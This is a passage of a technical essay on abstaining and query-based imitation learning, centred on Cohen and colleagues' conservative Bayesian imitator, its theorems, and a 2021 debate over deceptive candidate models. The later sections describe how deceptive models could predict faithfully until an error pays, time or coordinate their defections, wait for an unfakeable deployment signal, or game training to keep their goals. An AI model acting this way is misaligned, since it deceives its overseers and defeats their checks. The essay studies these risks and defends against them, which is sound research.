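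An office can also reduce errors by accepting more queries. For any $\alpha$ from 0 up to 1, the algorithm makes on the order of $T^{\alpha}$ errors and $dT^{1-\alpha}$ false abstentions. With $\alpha=1/4$, it makes about 32 errors and 316,000 false abstentions, ignoring constants.

The bound on false abstentions requires an oblivious adversary, which fixes all its injections in advance. The proof puts the clean requests in a random order and argues that the latest one is no more likely than the others to cause a false abstention. If the adversary reacts to earlier requests or decisions, a different order would have produced different injections, so the argument fails. Blanchard and colleagues have a separate algorithm for adaptive adversaries, but only for some classes. For linear rules with $p$ features and $T$ requests, its bound on errors includes a term of order $p^5\ln^5T$. With two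 features and a million requests, this term is about 16 million, ignoring constants.

### Which of the clerk's decisions the imitator sees

The algorithms for an unknown distribution need the clerk's decision after every request. Blanchard and colleagues also study censored feedback, in which the learner sees the clerk's decision only when it doesn't abstain. Against an oblivious adversary, their learner achieves nearly the same guarantee. It keeps all past requests without the decisions, discards candidates only after errors, and starts again with the full class at regular intervals. The algorithm for a known distribution works unchanged under censored feedback, because it uses the clerk's decisions only after errors.

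In the office, though, the imitator sees the clerk's decision only when it queries. Every algorithm in the injection model relies on feedback about its errors, so none of these guarantees applies here.

*Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021) studies a learner that sees the right answer only when it abstains. The paper's example is a smart speaker that can abstain by sending difficult requests to a larger model in the cloud. The candidates may themselves abstain, and the learner is compared with the candidate that abstains least among those that make no errors. The learner follows the surviving candidates when they agree. When they disagree, it abstains with probability $p$, and otherwise gives any answer that one of them recommends. After each of these random abstentions, it discards the candidates that would have answered wrongly.

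With $N$ candidates, the learner makes at most $9N\ln(2N/\delta)/p$ errors and abstains about $pT$ times more than the comparison candidate. With ten candidates, $p=0.1$ and $\delta=0.01$, this allows about 6,800 errors and 101,000 extra abstentions in a million requests. With a million candidates, the error bound exceeds the number of requests. With that many candidates, Helmbold and Panizza's imitator made at most 179 unseen mistakes and about as many queries, but one candidate had to answer every request correctly. Gangrade and colleagues' guarantee does not require such a candidate, and it holds even if the adversary reacts to everything the learner does.

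### The clerk's workload and the remaining errors

The theorem doesn't count abstentions on injected requests, but somebody still has to deal with those requests. If a fraudster injects 500,000 doubtful invoices, the imitator can pass every one to the clerk without using up any of its false abstentions. Cortes and colleagues use a fixed penalty for every abstention, so these would count. At a penalty of 0.1 per abstention, they would add up to the equivalent of 50,000 errors. That penalty also makes one error equivalent to ten abstentions, even when the error concerns $1 million. Their results extend to a penalty that varies with the request, so an office could set a lower penalty for abstaining on large payments.

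A related difficulty arises when the imitator's decisions influence later requests. With a known distribution, the cap on errors holds for any sequence of requests, even one that reacts to the imitator, but the cap on false abstentions covers only requests drawn from a fixed clean distribution. If honest suppliers start billing in smaller amounts because the imitator pays early, their new invoices no longer count as clean, and the imitator may query all of them without violating the theorem.

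Blanchard and colleagues illustrate their model with computer processors that guess which branch of a program will run next. A wrong guess wastes a little time, and the right answer always follows. But an office that pays the wrong supplier may never recover the money. All of Halving's 19 errors, or all of these 480, could fall on the largest payments.

These algorithms also assume a clerk who follows one fixed rule without error. As with halving, a single error by the clerk can eliminate the clerk's true rule, and none of the bounds applies after that. Goel and colleagues list clerks who make random errors as an open problem, and a clerk who approves some kinds of request only 70% of the time doesn't fit the model.

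## A Bayesian imitator that defers when its models disagree

The imitator that Cohen and colleagues designed can handle a clerk who approves some kinds of request only 70% of the time, because its candidate models assign probabilities to the clerk's decisions. It also works without restarts and learns only from queries, as the office requires.

### Taking the lowest probability

The developers fix a number α between 0 and 1. On each request, the imitator then does the following:

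1. Rank the candidates by posterior weight, heaviest first.
2. Keep a candidate if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the candidates above it.
3. Find the lowest probability that any kept candidate gives to each action.
4. Take each action with that lowest probability, and query the clerk with whatever probability is left over.

If $K$ is the set of kept candidates, the probability of a query is

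$$\theta=1-\sum_{a}\min_{\pi\in K}\pi(a).$$

Suppose the imitator has three candidates:

| Candidate | Posterior weight | Approve | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

With α = 0.01, the imitator keeps all three models. The lowest probabilities they assign are 0.2 for approving and 0.1 for refusing, so the imitator approves 20% of the time, refuses 10% and queries the remaining 70%.

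Suppose the imitator queries the clerk, who approves the request. The weights become about 0.797, 0.190 and 0.013, and C's weight is just high enough to keep it in the set. If the clerk approves a second request of the same kind, C's weight falls to 0.003 and the imitator drops it. The lowest probabilities among the remaining models are now 0.6 and 0.1, so the chance of a query falls to 30%.

With α = 0.1, the imitator would have ignored C from the start. A lower α makes it consider less likely candidates, so it queries for longer.

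### Why the minimum keeps rare events rare

Suppose candidate A describes the clerk exactly. On the first request, the imitator refuses on its own with probability 0.1 and queries the clerk with probability 0.7. When queried, the clerk refuses with probability 0.1. The total probability of a refusal is 0.17, compared with 0.10 if the clerk had decided alone.

This increase has a general limit. As long as the imitator keeps the true candidate, the lowest probability of an action can't exceed the clerk's own probability $d(a)$. Queries add another $\theta\,d(a)$, so

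$$P(a)\le(1+\theta)\,d(a).$$

No action becomes more than twice as likely on any one request, and an action the clerk never takes stays impossible. An imitator that averaged its candidates would lack this protection. If B gave a 1% chance of approving a payment the clerk would never approve, B's weight of 0.25 would make the averaging imitator approve it one time in 400.

Cohen and colleagues argue that small probabilities deserve this special care because people work hard to keep the worst events very unlikely. Raising the chance of an event from one in a billion to 1% is therefore usually much more worrying than raising it from 1% to 2%. If the clerk never does something, the clerk may have an extremely good reason.

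### The five theorems

Let $w$ be the prior weight of the true candidate, $\theta_t$ the probability of a query on request $t$, and $|A|$ the number of possible actions. The same quantity appears in most of the theorems:

$$s=|A|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right).$$

All five theorems assume realizability. The last two also assume that neither the clerk nor the suppliers react to whether the clerk or the imitator made an earlier decision.

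The first theorem limits queries:

$$\mathbb E\left[\sum_{t}\theta_t^3\right]\le s.$$

The sum runs over an endless deployment, so the probability of a query must fall towards zero, but the total number of queries may still be infinite. For example, if $\theta_t=1/\sqrt t$, the cubes add up to about 2.6, but the imitator makes about 2,000 queries in the first million requests and never stops querying.

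The cube arises because the imitator learns only when it queries. A standard argument bounds the sum of squared disagreements between candidates on the decisions the imitator sees. The imitator sees each decision with probability $\theta_t$, which adds a third factor of $\theta_t$.

The second theorem concerns the set of kept candidates:

$$P(\text{the true candidate always stays in the set})\ge 1-\frac{\alpha}{w}.$$

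The proof tracks 1 divided by the true candidate's posterior weight. This number never rises on average, because the clerk's decisions tend to favour the candidate that describes the clerk. The number starts at $1/w$, and the true candidate can drop out only if the number reaches $1/\alpha$. If $w$ is 0.01 and $\alpha$ is 0.0001, it would have to grow a hundredfold. A positive number that never rises on average has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching a hundred times its starting value, so the true candidate has at most a 1% chance of ever dropping out.

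The third theorem shows that the imitator's own decisions approach the clerk's. If the true candidate always stays in the set, then

$$\mathbb E\left[\sum_t\Bigl(\sum_a\bigl|\min_{\pi\in K_t}\pi(a)-d_t(a)\bigr|\Bigr)^3\right]\le\frac{s}{1-\alpha/w}.$$

This follows from the first theorem, because the gap between the imitator and the clerk on any request is at most $\theta_t$.

The fourth compares whole histories. Under the same condition, the KL divergence over the first $t$ requests, with the imitator first, is at most

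$$\frac{s^{1/3}}{(1-\alpha/w)^2}\,t^{2/3}-\ln\left(1-\frac{\alpha}{w}\right).$$

The total may grow without limit, but more slowly than the number of requests, so the average per request goes to zero.

The fifth, which Cohen and colleagues call "Preserving Unlikeliness", is the main safety result. Let $p_d$ be the probability of some bad event within $t$ requests if the clerk makes every decision. Let $p_i$ be the probability, with the imitator running, that the event happens while the true candidate stays in the set throughout. Then

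$$p_i\le\frac{t^2s}{\left(\ln\dfrac{t^2s}{27\,p_d}-3\ln\ln\Bigl(1+\dfrac{(t^2s)^{1/3}}{3\,p_d^{1/3}}\Bigr)\right)^3}.$$

This bound goes to zero as $p_d$ does, but only about as fast as $1/(\ln(1/p_d))^3$. The rate is slow because the proof has to allow for the possibility that a bad event happens mainly in rare histories where the imitator is unusually uncertain and makes far more requests than usual. Each request can multiply the probability of an event by up to $1+\theta_t$, and the first theorem limits the $\theta_t$ only on average.

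### A travel agent with three clients

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on an invented travel agency with three clients. When a client needs a restaurant, the demonstrator answers four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. The demonstrator says yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client and the question. The imitator must learn all 12 probabilities, so there are $3^{12}=531{,}441$ candidate models.

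A client quits if the recommendations become more than 100 times as likely under some other set of probabilities as under the right one. The client also quits after a single "no" where they always want "yes".

Over 20 runs with α = $10^{-14}$, the imitator queried the demonstrator on an average of 487 of 32,768 steps, with a spread of 53, and no client ever quit. On most steps, no client needed a restaurant and the candidates all agreed. About 12,300 steps involved a real request, so the imitator passed roughly 4% of those to the demonstrator.

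The imitator was still very cautious. In one run, after 1,000 steps, the leading candidate gave one set of answers for the second client a probability of 0.222. The imitator used 0.111 because it had kept a candidate whose posterior weight was only about one in five million.

A rough calculation explains why so few queries were enough. Suppose the true probability of "yes" is 1/3 and a rival candidate puts it at 2/3. Each answer multiplies the odds against the rival by about 1.26 on average, so the odds reach $10^{14}$ to one after about 140 answers. Three clients would then need about 420 queries. In cases like this, the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of $1/\alpha$.

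With equal prior weights and 17 possible actions, the theorem caps the summed cubes at about $2\times10^{50}$. The actual sum can't have averaged more than about 487, because a cubed probability is never larger than the probability itself. Part of the gap arises because the proof allows for $1/\alpha$ kept candidates, which is $10^{14}$ here, although the whole class has only about half a million. Using the class size instead would still leave a cap of about $10^{42}$.

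The second theorem does much better. It limits the chance that the true candidate ever drops out to about one in 190 million.

### How many queries the worst case needs

Part of the gap arises because the travel agency is an easy case. Suppose instead that there are a million deterministic candidates with equal prior weights, and α is $10^{-8}$. All the candidates that have matched the clerk so far have equal weight, and the imitator keeps every one. If any two of them disagree on a request, the lowest probability they assign to each action is zero, so the imitator is certain to query.

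This is the enumeration algorithm from KWIK learning. It therefore makes 999,999 queries on invoices sorted cent by cent, and the sum of the cubes is also 999,999. The theorem's upper bound on that sum is $4.8\times10^{31}$.

So the worst-case number of queries must grow at least in proportion to $1/w$. If α is a fixed fraction of $w$, the cap grows roughly as $1/w^4$. Cohen and colleagues don't know whether a better rate is possible, but the post announcing their work, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, suggests that the bounds could be much tighter.

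The growth matters more for larger classes. In principle, the class could contain every program that runs in linear time, with a prior weight that halves for each extra bit of length. A clerk who takes 1,000 bits to describe would start with a weight of about $10^{-301}$. If α is a hundredth of that weight, the cap on the summed cubes has more than 1,200 digits.

### Testing the main theorem with numbers

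A more favourable case has two actions and a prior weight of 0.01 for the true candidate. With α = 0.0001, this candidate has at most a 1% chance of ever dropping out, and $s$ is about $4.8\times10^{15}$.

The proof of the fifth theorem passes through a simpler inequality:

$$p_d\ge p_i\,\exp\left(-\Bigl(\frac{t^2s}{p_i}\Bigr)^{1/3}\right).$$

The theorem is informative only if $p_d$ is small enough to rule out $p_i=1$, which for a single request means $p_d$ must be below $e^{-s^{1/3}}$. The cube root of $4.8\times10^{15}$ is about 169,000, so the clerk's probability of causing the event must be below $e^{-169{,}000}$, or about one in $10^{73{,}000}$. To guarantee that the imitator's probability is at most 1%, the clerk's would have to be below about $e^{-784{,}000}$. Over a million requests, the exponent 169,000 becomes about 1.7 billion.

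For comparison, a one-in-a-billion event has probability about $e^{-21}$. Nobody could establish that a clerk's chance of making some mistake is anywhere near as low as the theorem needs.

Changing α only moves the problem:

| α | Limit on the chance that the true candidate drops out | Cap on the summed cubes | For one request, the clerk's probability must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10% | $4.8\times10^{12}$ | $e^{-16{,}900}$ |
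| 0.0001 | 1% | $4.8\times10^{15}$ | $e^{-169{,}000}$ |
| 0.000001 | 0.01% | $4.8\times10^{21}$ | $e^{-16{,}900{,}000}$ |

Dividing α by ten makes the true candidate ten times less likely to drop out, but multiplies the cap on the cubes by 1,000 and the exponent by ten. If α rises to 0.01, the second theorem no longer guarantees anything about the true candidate, and the exponent is still about 1,700.

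To reduce the dependence on $w$, Cohen and colleagues suggest letting the clerk decide the first requests alone and using the resulting posterior weight as the new prior weight. If each decision rules out candidates holding half the remaining weight, the true candidate's weight doubles each time and rises from one in a million to nearly 1 after about 20 decisions. With the sorted invoices, the weight would barely change. But even if this training raises $w$ to 0.8, keeping the drop-out risk at 1% requires α = 0.008, and the clerk's probability must then be below $e^{-547}$ for a single request.

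The KL bound has the same weakness. With $w=0.01$ and $\alpha=0.0001$, it limits the divergence over a million requests to about 1.7 billion, but the factor of two per request already limits it to about 693,000. The theorem gives a tighter bound only after about $10^{16}$ requests.

### What an office could use

Cohen and colleagues gave the first proof that an imitator can approach its demonstrator's behavior without restarts, while querying the demonstrator less and less often and keeping sufficiently unlikely events unlikely. But an office can't use their formulas to work out how many queries to expect or how safe a particular payment is.

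Two parts of the argument do give usable numbers. The first concerns actions the clerk would never take. The imitator can take such an action only if the true candidate has dropped out, and the chance that it ever drops out is at most $\alpha/w$. With a million equally weighted candidates and $\alpha = 10^{-8}$, the chance that the imitator ever takes such an action is at most 1%, however many requests arrive and whoever sends them.

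The second is the factor $1+\theta$, which over 20 requests can multiply the probability of an event by at most $2^{20}$, or about a million. A one-in-a-billion event would then have a probability of at most about 0.1%, plus the chance that the true candidate drops out. The factor is often much smaller, and the imitator can calculate it. If the imitator queries with probability 0.01 on each of 100 requests, the product of the factors is 2.7.

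An office could use this to set a limit of, say, 10. The imitator would keep a running product of the factors and, before it exceeded 10, start handing every request to the clerk. Requests that are certain to go to the clerk add no risk, because the clerk decides them exactly as before. No event could become more than ten times as likely as under the clerk, again apart from the drop-out risk. But none of the theorems shows how soon the imitator would reach the limit, so the clerk might end up with nearly all the work.

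Running the imitator exactly also requires a posterior weight for every candidate, which is impractical for a large class. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) examines learned approximations to Bayesian predictors and warns that their errors may concentrate in situations that have low prior probability or seldom occur in the training data. An approximation can also alter the timing of an agent's decision to hand over control. These errors are serious here because the safety argument depends on low-weight candidates and on querying at the right moment.

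### The pessimistic agent

The idea of acting on the worst plausible model came from an earlier agent that pursues reward rather than imitating anyone, which Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. The agent collects its most probable models of the world until they cover a fraction β of the posterior weight, perhaps 95%. It then chooses the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models. It lets the demonstrator decide instead when the demonstrator might do much better than this plan, or when the plan's worst-case expected reward is zero.

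The main safety theorem covers events that have never happened before, including ones the developers didn't think of. Suppose the office has never paid a company that later turns out to be under sanctions. An altered model of the world could match the true one except that all reward stops forever once the office makes such a payment. The agent can't tell the two models apart until that happens. If β is high enough, the agent probably keeps the altered model in its set, so any plan that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then picks another plan or lets the demonstrator decide.

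The chance that the agent itself ever causes the event for the first time is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{w_E},$$

where $w_E$ is the prior weight of the altered model. With β = 0.9999 and $w_E=0.005$, this is 2%. The theorem requires a class that includes these altered models, and an event that takes a long description may have a very small $w_E$.

Cohen and Hutter also proved that the agent eventually gets at least as much reward as the demonstrator and that its queries become rare, but they gave no rate for either. The agent doesn't come to behave like the demonstrator, though. In their example, the demonstrator chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads gives twice the reward. However pessimistic the agent is, it chooses heads more than half the time in the long run. A difference like this could cause harm if the demonstrator is a clerk who has reasons for a choice that the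 reward doesn't reflect. The later imitator instead takes its minimum over models of the demonstrator, and it doesn't pursue a reward.

### Estimating the risk of harm

A set of plausible models, chosen by the same rule with the same α, can also be used to check another system's actions. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) let each model be a theory of the world that gives a probability of harm for every proposed action. They take the highest probability of harm among the plausible theories, instead of the lowest probability of an action. If α is less than $\delta w$, where $w$ is now the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ this maximum is at least the true risk for every action at all times.

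Suppose three theories have posterior weights of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and their estimates of a payment's risk are 0.1%, 0.5% and 30%. The weighted average is about 1.7%, so an office that blocks payments with a risk above 2% would let this one through. With α = 0.01, the maximum is 30% and the office would block the payment. With α = 0.1, the third theory is excluded and the maximum is only 0.5%, which is lower than the average.

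Bengio and colleagues also show that the limit on how often the true theory loses weight is essentially the best possible. Suppose the true theory gives the first observation a probability of 1%, a rival gives it 100%, and the two agree about everything afterwards. The observation occurs one time in a hundred, and when it does, the true theory's weight relative to the rival's falls by 99% and never recovers.

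The experiment used a simulated gambling machine with ten options. One of 1,024 possible hidden patterns determines the rewards, and the machine explodes if a reward is too high. With α near zero, the check blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near one, it blocked little and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as averaging over the theories. When α was large, the check usually underestimated the risk of options that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

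Even a check that used the true theory failed when it allowed a 10% risk per action, because 25 actions at that risk have a 93% chance of causing an explosion. Similarly, an office that accepts a 0.01% risk of harm on each payment could expect up to 100 harmful payments in a million.

This bound does not limit how often the check blocks harmless actions. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem and suggest that a demonstrator could help by showing which actions are safe. Searching for the most alarming plausible theory for each action is also much harder than estimating the posterior alone.

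Later proposals average instead of taking the maximum. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) recommends estimating the expected probability of harm across all plausible explanations. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a trained predictor that approximates the Bayesian posterior and blocks an output if it would raise the estimated risk of harm too far above that of abstaining. Their theorem concerns the training process:

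$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor})\le C\,R.$$

Here $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss before training, and $C$ is the most by which training can multiply that share. If $R$ were $10^{-12}$ and $C$ were 1,000, the chance would be one in a billion. The paper doesn't measure either number, but it argues that both should be small because a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and training never rewards it for doing so. The theorem also doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. If the evidence so far makes a fraudulent supplier look harmless, a perfect predictor of this kind would let the payment through.

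## Candidate models that imitate faithfully until an error pays

Two candidates can agree about every decision the clerk has made so far and still disagree about the next one. Usually the disagreement is accidental, but a deceptive model is one that predicts the demonstrator correctly until a wrong prediction serves some other end. It might match the clerk on 700,000 requests and then approve a $1 million payment to a fraudster. Until then, no test on past decisions can expose it, because it has predicted all of them correctly.

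A very large class of candidate programs may include some that plan towards goals of their own. Such a program could predict accurately for as long as accuracy keeps it in use, then err when an error would advance its goal. AI safety researchers call preventing this the inner alignment problem. Michael Cohen presented the conservative imitator as a theoretical solution in his announcement, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. In the exchange that followed in 2021, Paul Christiano, Vanessa Kosoy, Evan Hubinger and others argued about what that solution would require and whether it would carry over to neural networks.

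### One honest candidate can block the rest

Suppose 999 deceptive candidates and one honest one remain, and an invoice arrives that the 999 would approve and the honest one would refuse. Because the candidates disagree, the imitator queries the clerk. The clerk refuses the invoice, and the posterior weight of all 999 falls to zero. One honest candidate can block any number of deceptive ones, as long as it is still in the set the imitator consults.

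Koen Holtman, commenting on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, gave an example of what happens when α is too large. There are ten billion equally weighted candidates, and nearly all of them are deceptive and plan towards different goals. While a human stands by with a hammer, ready to smash the machine if it misbehaves, every candidate recommends good behaviour. When the human looks away, all the deceptive candidates recommend killing the human, because that helps with almost any goal. With α = 10⁻⁴, the imitator consults only 10,000 candidates, and the honest one has a one-in-a-million chance of being among them. With α below one in ten billion, the imitator consults all ten billion and queries instead.

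Holtman also noticed that, in the first case, the dead demonstrator answers every later query by doing nothing. The imitator therefore gradually learns to do nothing, which counts as good imitation under the theorem.

The veto applies only to the imitator's outputs. Kosoy pointed out that a candidate could in principle also do harm through physical side effects of the computer running it.

### Christiano's hard case

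Christiano described a situation in which deferring takes a very large number of queries. There are $N$ candidates, one honest and the rest deceptive, and $N$ decisions that could be catastrophic. On one decision, all the deceptive candidates make the same catastrophic prediction and only the honest one dissents. On each of the others, a single deceptive candidate dissents from the rest. The imitator cannot determine whether the lone dissenter is the honest candidate, so it has to query on all $N$ decisions.

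With a million candidates, eliminating the deceptive ones can take 999,999 queries. An ordinary query eliminates one deceptive candidate, while the query on the catastrophic decision eliminates all that remain. If that decision comes at a random point, the imitator makes about half a million queries on average.

The invoices sorted cent by cent forced the same number of queries, but only because they arrived in a special order. Deceptive candidates can force that many in any order, since each can err at its own moment. The number of queries again grows at least in proportion to $1/w$, where $w$ is the true candidate's prior weight. Christiano thought $w$ was probably below $2^{-10^{14}}$.

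Cohen expected the early phase to need far fewer queries than this. He guessed that at least half of the candidates that start with more weight than the true model would mispredict any given paragraph of text. While that holds, each observation at least halves the number of rivals, and the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of $1/w$. The rivals that survive this phase can all predict the clerk correctly, and they differ in when they deliberately deviate from his behavior. From then on, the number of queries depends on how much weight the deceptive candidates have compared with the honest one.

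### Kosoy's algorithm

Kosoy sketched an algorithm whose cost depends on that comparison. It assumes that there are two possible actions and that neither the clerk nor the candidates randomize. The developers must know two numbers: $\delta$, a lower bound on the prior weight of the true candidate, and $\varepsilon$, an upper bound on the combined prior weight of all the deceptive ones. The imitator first discards every candidate with a weight below $\delta$. On each request, it then does the following:

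1. Add up the prior weights of the surviving candidates that would approve, and of those that would refuse.
2. If one total is zero, or if one exceeds the other by more than $\varepsilon$, follow the larger.
3. Otherwise, query the clerk and discard the candidates that were wrong.

Removing the deceptive candidates could change the difference between the totals by at most $\varepsilon$. If the difference is larger than $\varepsilon$, the honest candidates alone would have given the same answer.

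To count the queries, let $P$ be the combined weight of the survivors. At a query the two totals differ by at most $\varepsilon$, so the larger is at most $(P+\varepsilon)/2$, and only one of the groups survives. The excess $P-\varepsilon$ therefore falls by at least half. Since $P$ starts at 1 or less, about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ queries bring it down to $2\varepsilon$. Each survivor weighs at least $\delta$, so at most $2\varepsilon/\delta$ candidates remain, and every further query eliminates at least one. The total is at most about

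$$\log_2\frac1\varepsilon+\frac{2\varepsilon}{\delta}.$$

With a million equally weighted candidates, 1,000 of them deceptive, this is about 2,010 queries. If only ten are deceptive, it is fewer than 40, and if half a million are, it is back to a million.

This reduction in queries requires the strong assumption that any prediction based only on honest candidates is safe. Suppose 600,000 candidates would approve a certain supplier's invoices and 400,000, including the one that matches the clerk, would refuse them. Kosoy's imitator would approve all the invoices without asking, while Cohen and colleagues' imitator would ask first.

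Christiano agreed that the algorithm resolves the question of how many queries are needed when the human is deterministic. If the human acts partly at random, a deceptive candidate could shift probabilities slightly instead of making an outright error, and Christiano expected the number of queries to rise to the order of $(\varepsilon/\delta)^2$. For a ratio of 1,000, that is a million queries. He also questioned Kosoy's assumption that querying is always safe, because many AI systems might stop and defer at the same time.

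### A hundred bits

If prior weights halve with each extra bit of a candidate's description, the ratio $\varepsilon/\delta$ depends mostly on whether an honest model of a person takes more bits to describe than a deceptive one. If models are a trillion bits long, Christiano wouldn't be surprised if the honest one needed 100 bits more. That is only one part in ten billion, but it gives the deceptive model $2^{100}$ times the prior weight of the honest one. At a billion queries per second, $2^{100}$ queries would take about 40 trillion years.

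Cohen's best guess was that the honest model is shorter. A deceptive model has to compute both what the clerk would do and when to depart from it. Removing the second computation would leave a shorter program that just imitates the clerk.

Christiano replied that part of a program can take longer to describe than the whole. For example, a few lines of code can compute a million digits of pi, but a program that lists them needs about a million characters. Similarly, a compact planner might reconstruct a model of the clerk that would take far more bits to write out. Perhaps developers could always reuse the planner's method of reconstruction in an honest model. Christiano said they could then use the shortest model without further protection, but he thought always being able to reuse the method was the difficult part. Cohen believes developers can do this, and described his research as preparation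 for the possibility that they can't.

Cohen also argued that a single deceptive candidate takes only one query to stop, even if it has a thousand times the weight of the truth, so stopping deceptive candidates takes many queries only if there are many of them. But, as Cohen conceded, if a deceptive model is 100 bits shorter than the honest one, adding up to 100 arbitrary bits to it yields about $2^{100}$ different deceptive models, none longer than the honest one.

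### When would they err?

A large number of deceptive candidates would still be easy to eliminate if they all erred on the same request. Cohen expected many of them to do so, because a candidate can gain much more from an error at some moments than at others. Spreading out their errors would exhaust the clerk and so help deceptive candidates in general, but no single candidate gains anything by erring at a moment that is worse for itself.

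Christiano answered that a competent candidate would avoid a popular moment to cause harm if its popularity made a query likely. Suppose there are two billion deceptive candidates and people will answer only a billion queries. Some of the two billion best opportunities for harm would then have at most a 50% chance of triggering a query, and a competent candidate would use one of those.

Cohen replies that the imitator queries whenever the deceptive candidate departs from the honest one, rather than rationing its queries among moments that look dangerous. A candidate that understands this can succeed only if others err first and the operators then raise α to reduce queries, which could push the honest candidate out of the set. Each candidate therefore has a reason to wait, and while it waits it predicts the clerk correctly. Cohen's reply depends on the operators not raising α, however many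 queries they face. An office whose clerk answers thousands of queries a day would be under pressure to raise it.

Hubinger suggested that the candidates might coordinate, all imitating the clerk perfectly until the imitator stopped consulting the true candidate, and then all erring together. Cohen's result covers this case because it bounds the chance that the true candidate ever drops out by $\alpha/w$. But α is hard to choose without knowing $w$. If α is too high, coordinated errors can succeed, as in Holtman's example.

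Cohen also doubted that deceptive candidates would take turns to err, because they don't interact, each has only one chance, and a candidate that refuses to cooperate benefits just as much from the others' sacrifice. A commenter called Ofer objected that their goals might be similar enough for them to prefer any deceptive candidate's success to none. Cohen thought this possible but expected such candidates to have little weight, because a world arranged for another candidate's goal would usually be almost worthless to them.

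### What gradient descent finds

Hubinger, who coined the term "inner alignment", first objected that Cohen had assumed the problem away by treating the trained model as a perfect Bayesian. He withdrew the objection after Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, explained that the Bayesian calculation represents the training process, which chooses among models that may be deceptive.

His revised objection was that real training doesn't compare all the candidates. Gradient descent adjusts a single network and ends at whichever well-performing model is easiest to reach. If that model is deceptive, an honest one elsewhere in the class can't be used to check it, because training hasn't found it. Training several networks may not help. Hubinger pointed to evidence that networks trained by the same process behave alike, and that larger ones vary less.

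Kosoy replied that any effective learning algorithm must approximate Bayesian reasoning to some extent, and suggested ways to obtain several plausible models. Developers could train from different random starting points or add noise. For each prediction, they could also train a second model to give the opposite answer and compare how easily the two models fit the data. Cohen expected a good search to find any model that a human could think of. But when another commenter objected that networks in an ensemble can share errors, Cohen agreed and said he claimed a solution only "for idealized Bayesian reasoning".

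Kosoy also proposed training the predictor in many artificial worlds, where errors do no damage, and rewarding it for abstaining when it is unsure. Training in $n$ worlds could reduce the chance of failure in the next world to the order of $1/n$. Hubinger objected that a deceptive model could wait for a signal that the developers can't fake, such as the factors of a number too large for them to factor. Kosoy answered that if the real world is drawn from the same distribution as the artificial ones, a model can't distinguish them. Hubinger doubted that this assumption could hold for any competitive system, since almost any text from the internet reveals something about the date.

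### Whether such models would arise at all

If training on human behaviour almost never produces deceptive models, the number of queries they require hardly matters. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) argues that advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, so an imitator that did would be imitating humans extremely poorly. Anyone who expects a very capable learner to fail this way therefore needs a careful argument, and the paper examines six.

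One argument that such candidates exist comes from a 2016 essay by Christiano, who thinks it may be correct. In this argument, some candidates explain the clerk's record as the output of intelligent beings in another, simpler universe. These beings suspect that a predictor somewhere is simulating them. They reproduce the clerk's decisions accurately to gain its trust, then insert an error that gives them influence over our world. "Intelligent beings pursue their interests" might be a short description, so such a candidate could have a high prior weight.

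Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings would have to pick our world, and the clerk's place in it, from all the worlds worth influencing. A rival candidate could pick from the same worlds without any beings, and they think it would be much simpler. This returns to the dispute about the digits of pi. Christiano thought in 2021 that the deceptive model gains its advantage by replacing a bad prior with a better one. Mentioning the beings shortens the description only if "whatever these beings would work out" is shorter than the better prior itself, and neither side has proved which is shorter.

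Kosoy suggested a prior that gives every candidate only a small penalty for describing how data from its world reach the predictor, so that the beings gain no advantage from that part of the description. Christiano feared that an attacker could exploit any remaining flaw in such a prior.

Hubinger and colleagues made a different argument in 2019. A trained network might contain a planner that knows it is in training. The planner gives the expected answers so that training won't alter its goal, and pursues the goal after deployment. Cohen and Hutter first note that the examples in that work concern reinforcement learning rather than imitation. They then make two objections:

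- Predicting a human doesn't require a planner to believe that it runs on a computer on Earth, or that anything continues after the current prediction. A planner without these beliefs would predict just as well and has no reason to deceive.
- During training, the planner's only useful contribution is to approve the output of the part that imitates the human. A constant "yes" would do that equally well, so training should gradually replace the planner or put its parameters to better use.

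They admit that the second objection isn't decisive. It becomes more complicated if the planner and the imitating part share parameters, and it depends on an architecture that future systems may not have.

David Krueger argued that "achieve X optimally" may be simpler to describe than "achieve X as a human would", so an imitator might learn the former. Cohen and Hutter reply that if optimal behaviour includes taking over the world to ensure X, no recorded human has behaved optimally, so the data rule out that model. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a good predictor must direct its own attention, and that the part which does so might seek resources in the outside world to improve its predictions. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part has only ever affected the computation around it, so the simplest model of its own actions includes only its effects on that computation.

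These replies are more persuasive about extinction than about harm in ordinary office work. A human clerk could easily approve one fraudulent invoice in a million requests, so an imitator that does the same isn't obviously a poor imitation. An attacker can also create a deceptive model on purpose, by training it to misbehave when a secret trigger appears in its input.

### Consensus sampling

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, apply a similar veto to models that developers have already trained. Their method replaces the posterior over candidates with a small number of models, $k$, and assumes that at least $s$ of them are safe, without knowing which. It needs to draw outputs from each model and calculate the probability that each gives to any output. The developers also choose a maximum number of rounds, $R$. In each round, the algorithm does the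 following:

1. Pick one of the $k$ models at random and draw an output $y$ from it.
2. Calculate the probability that every model gives to $y$.
3. Accept $y$ with probability equal to the average of the $s$ smallest of these numbers, divided by the average of all $k$.
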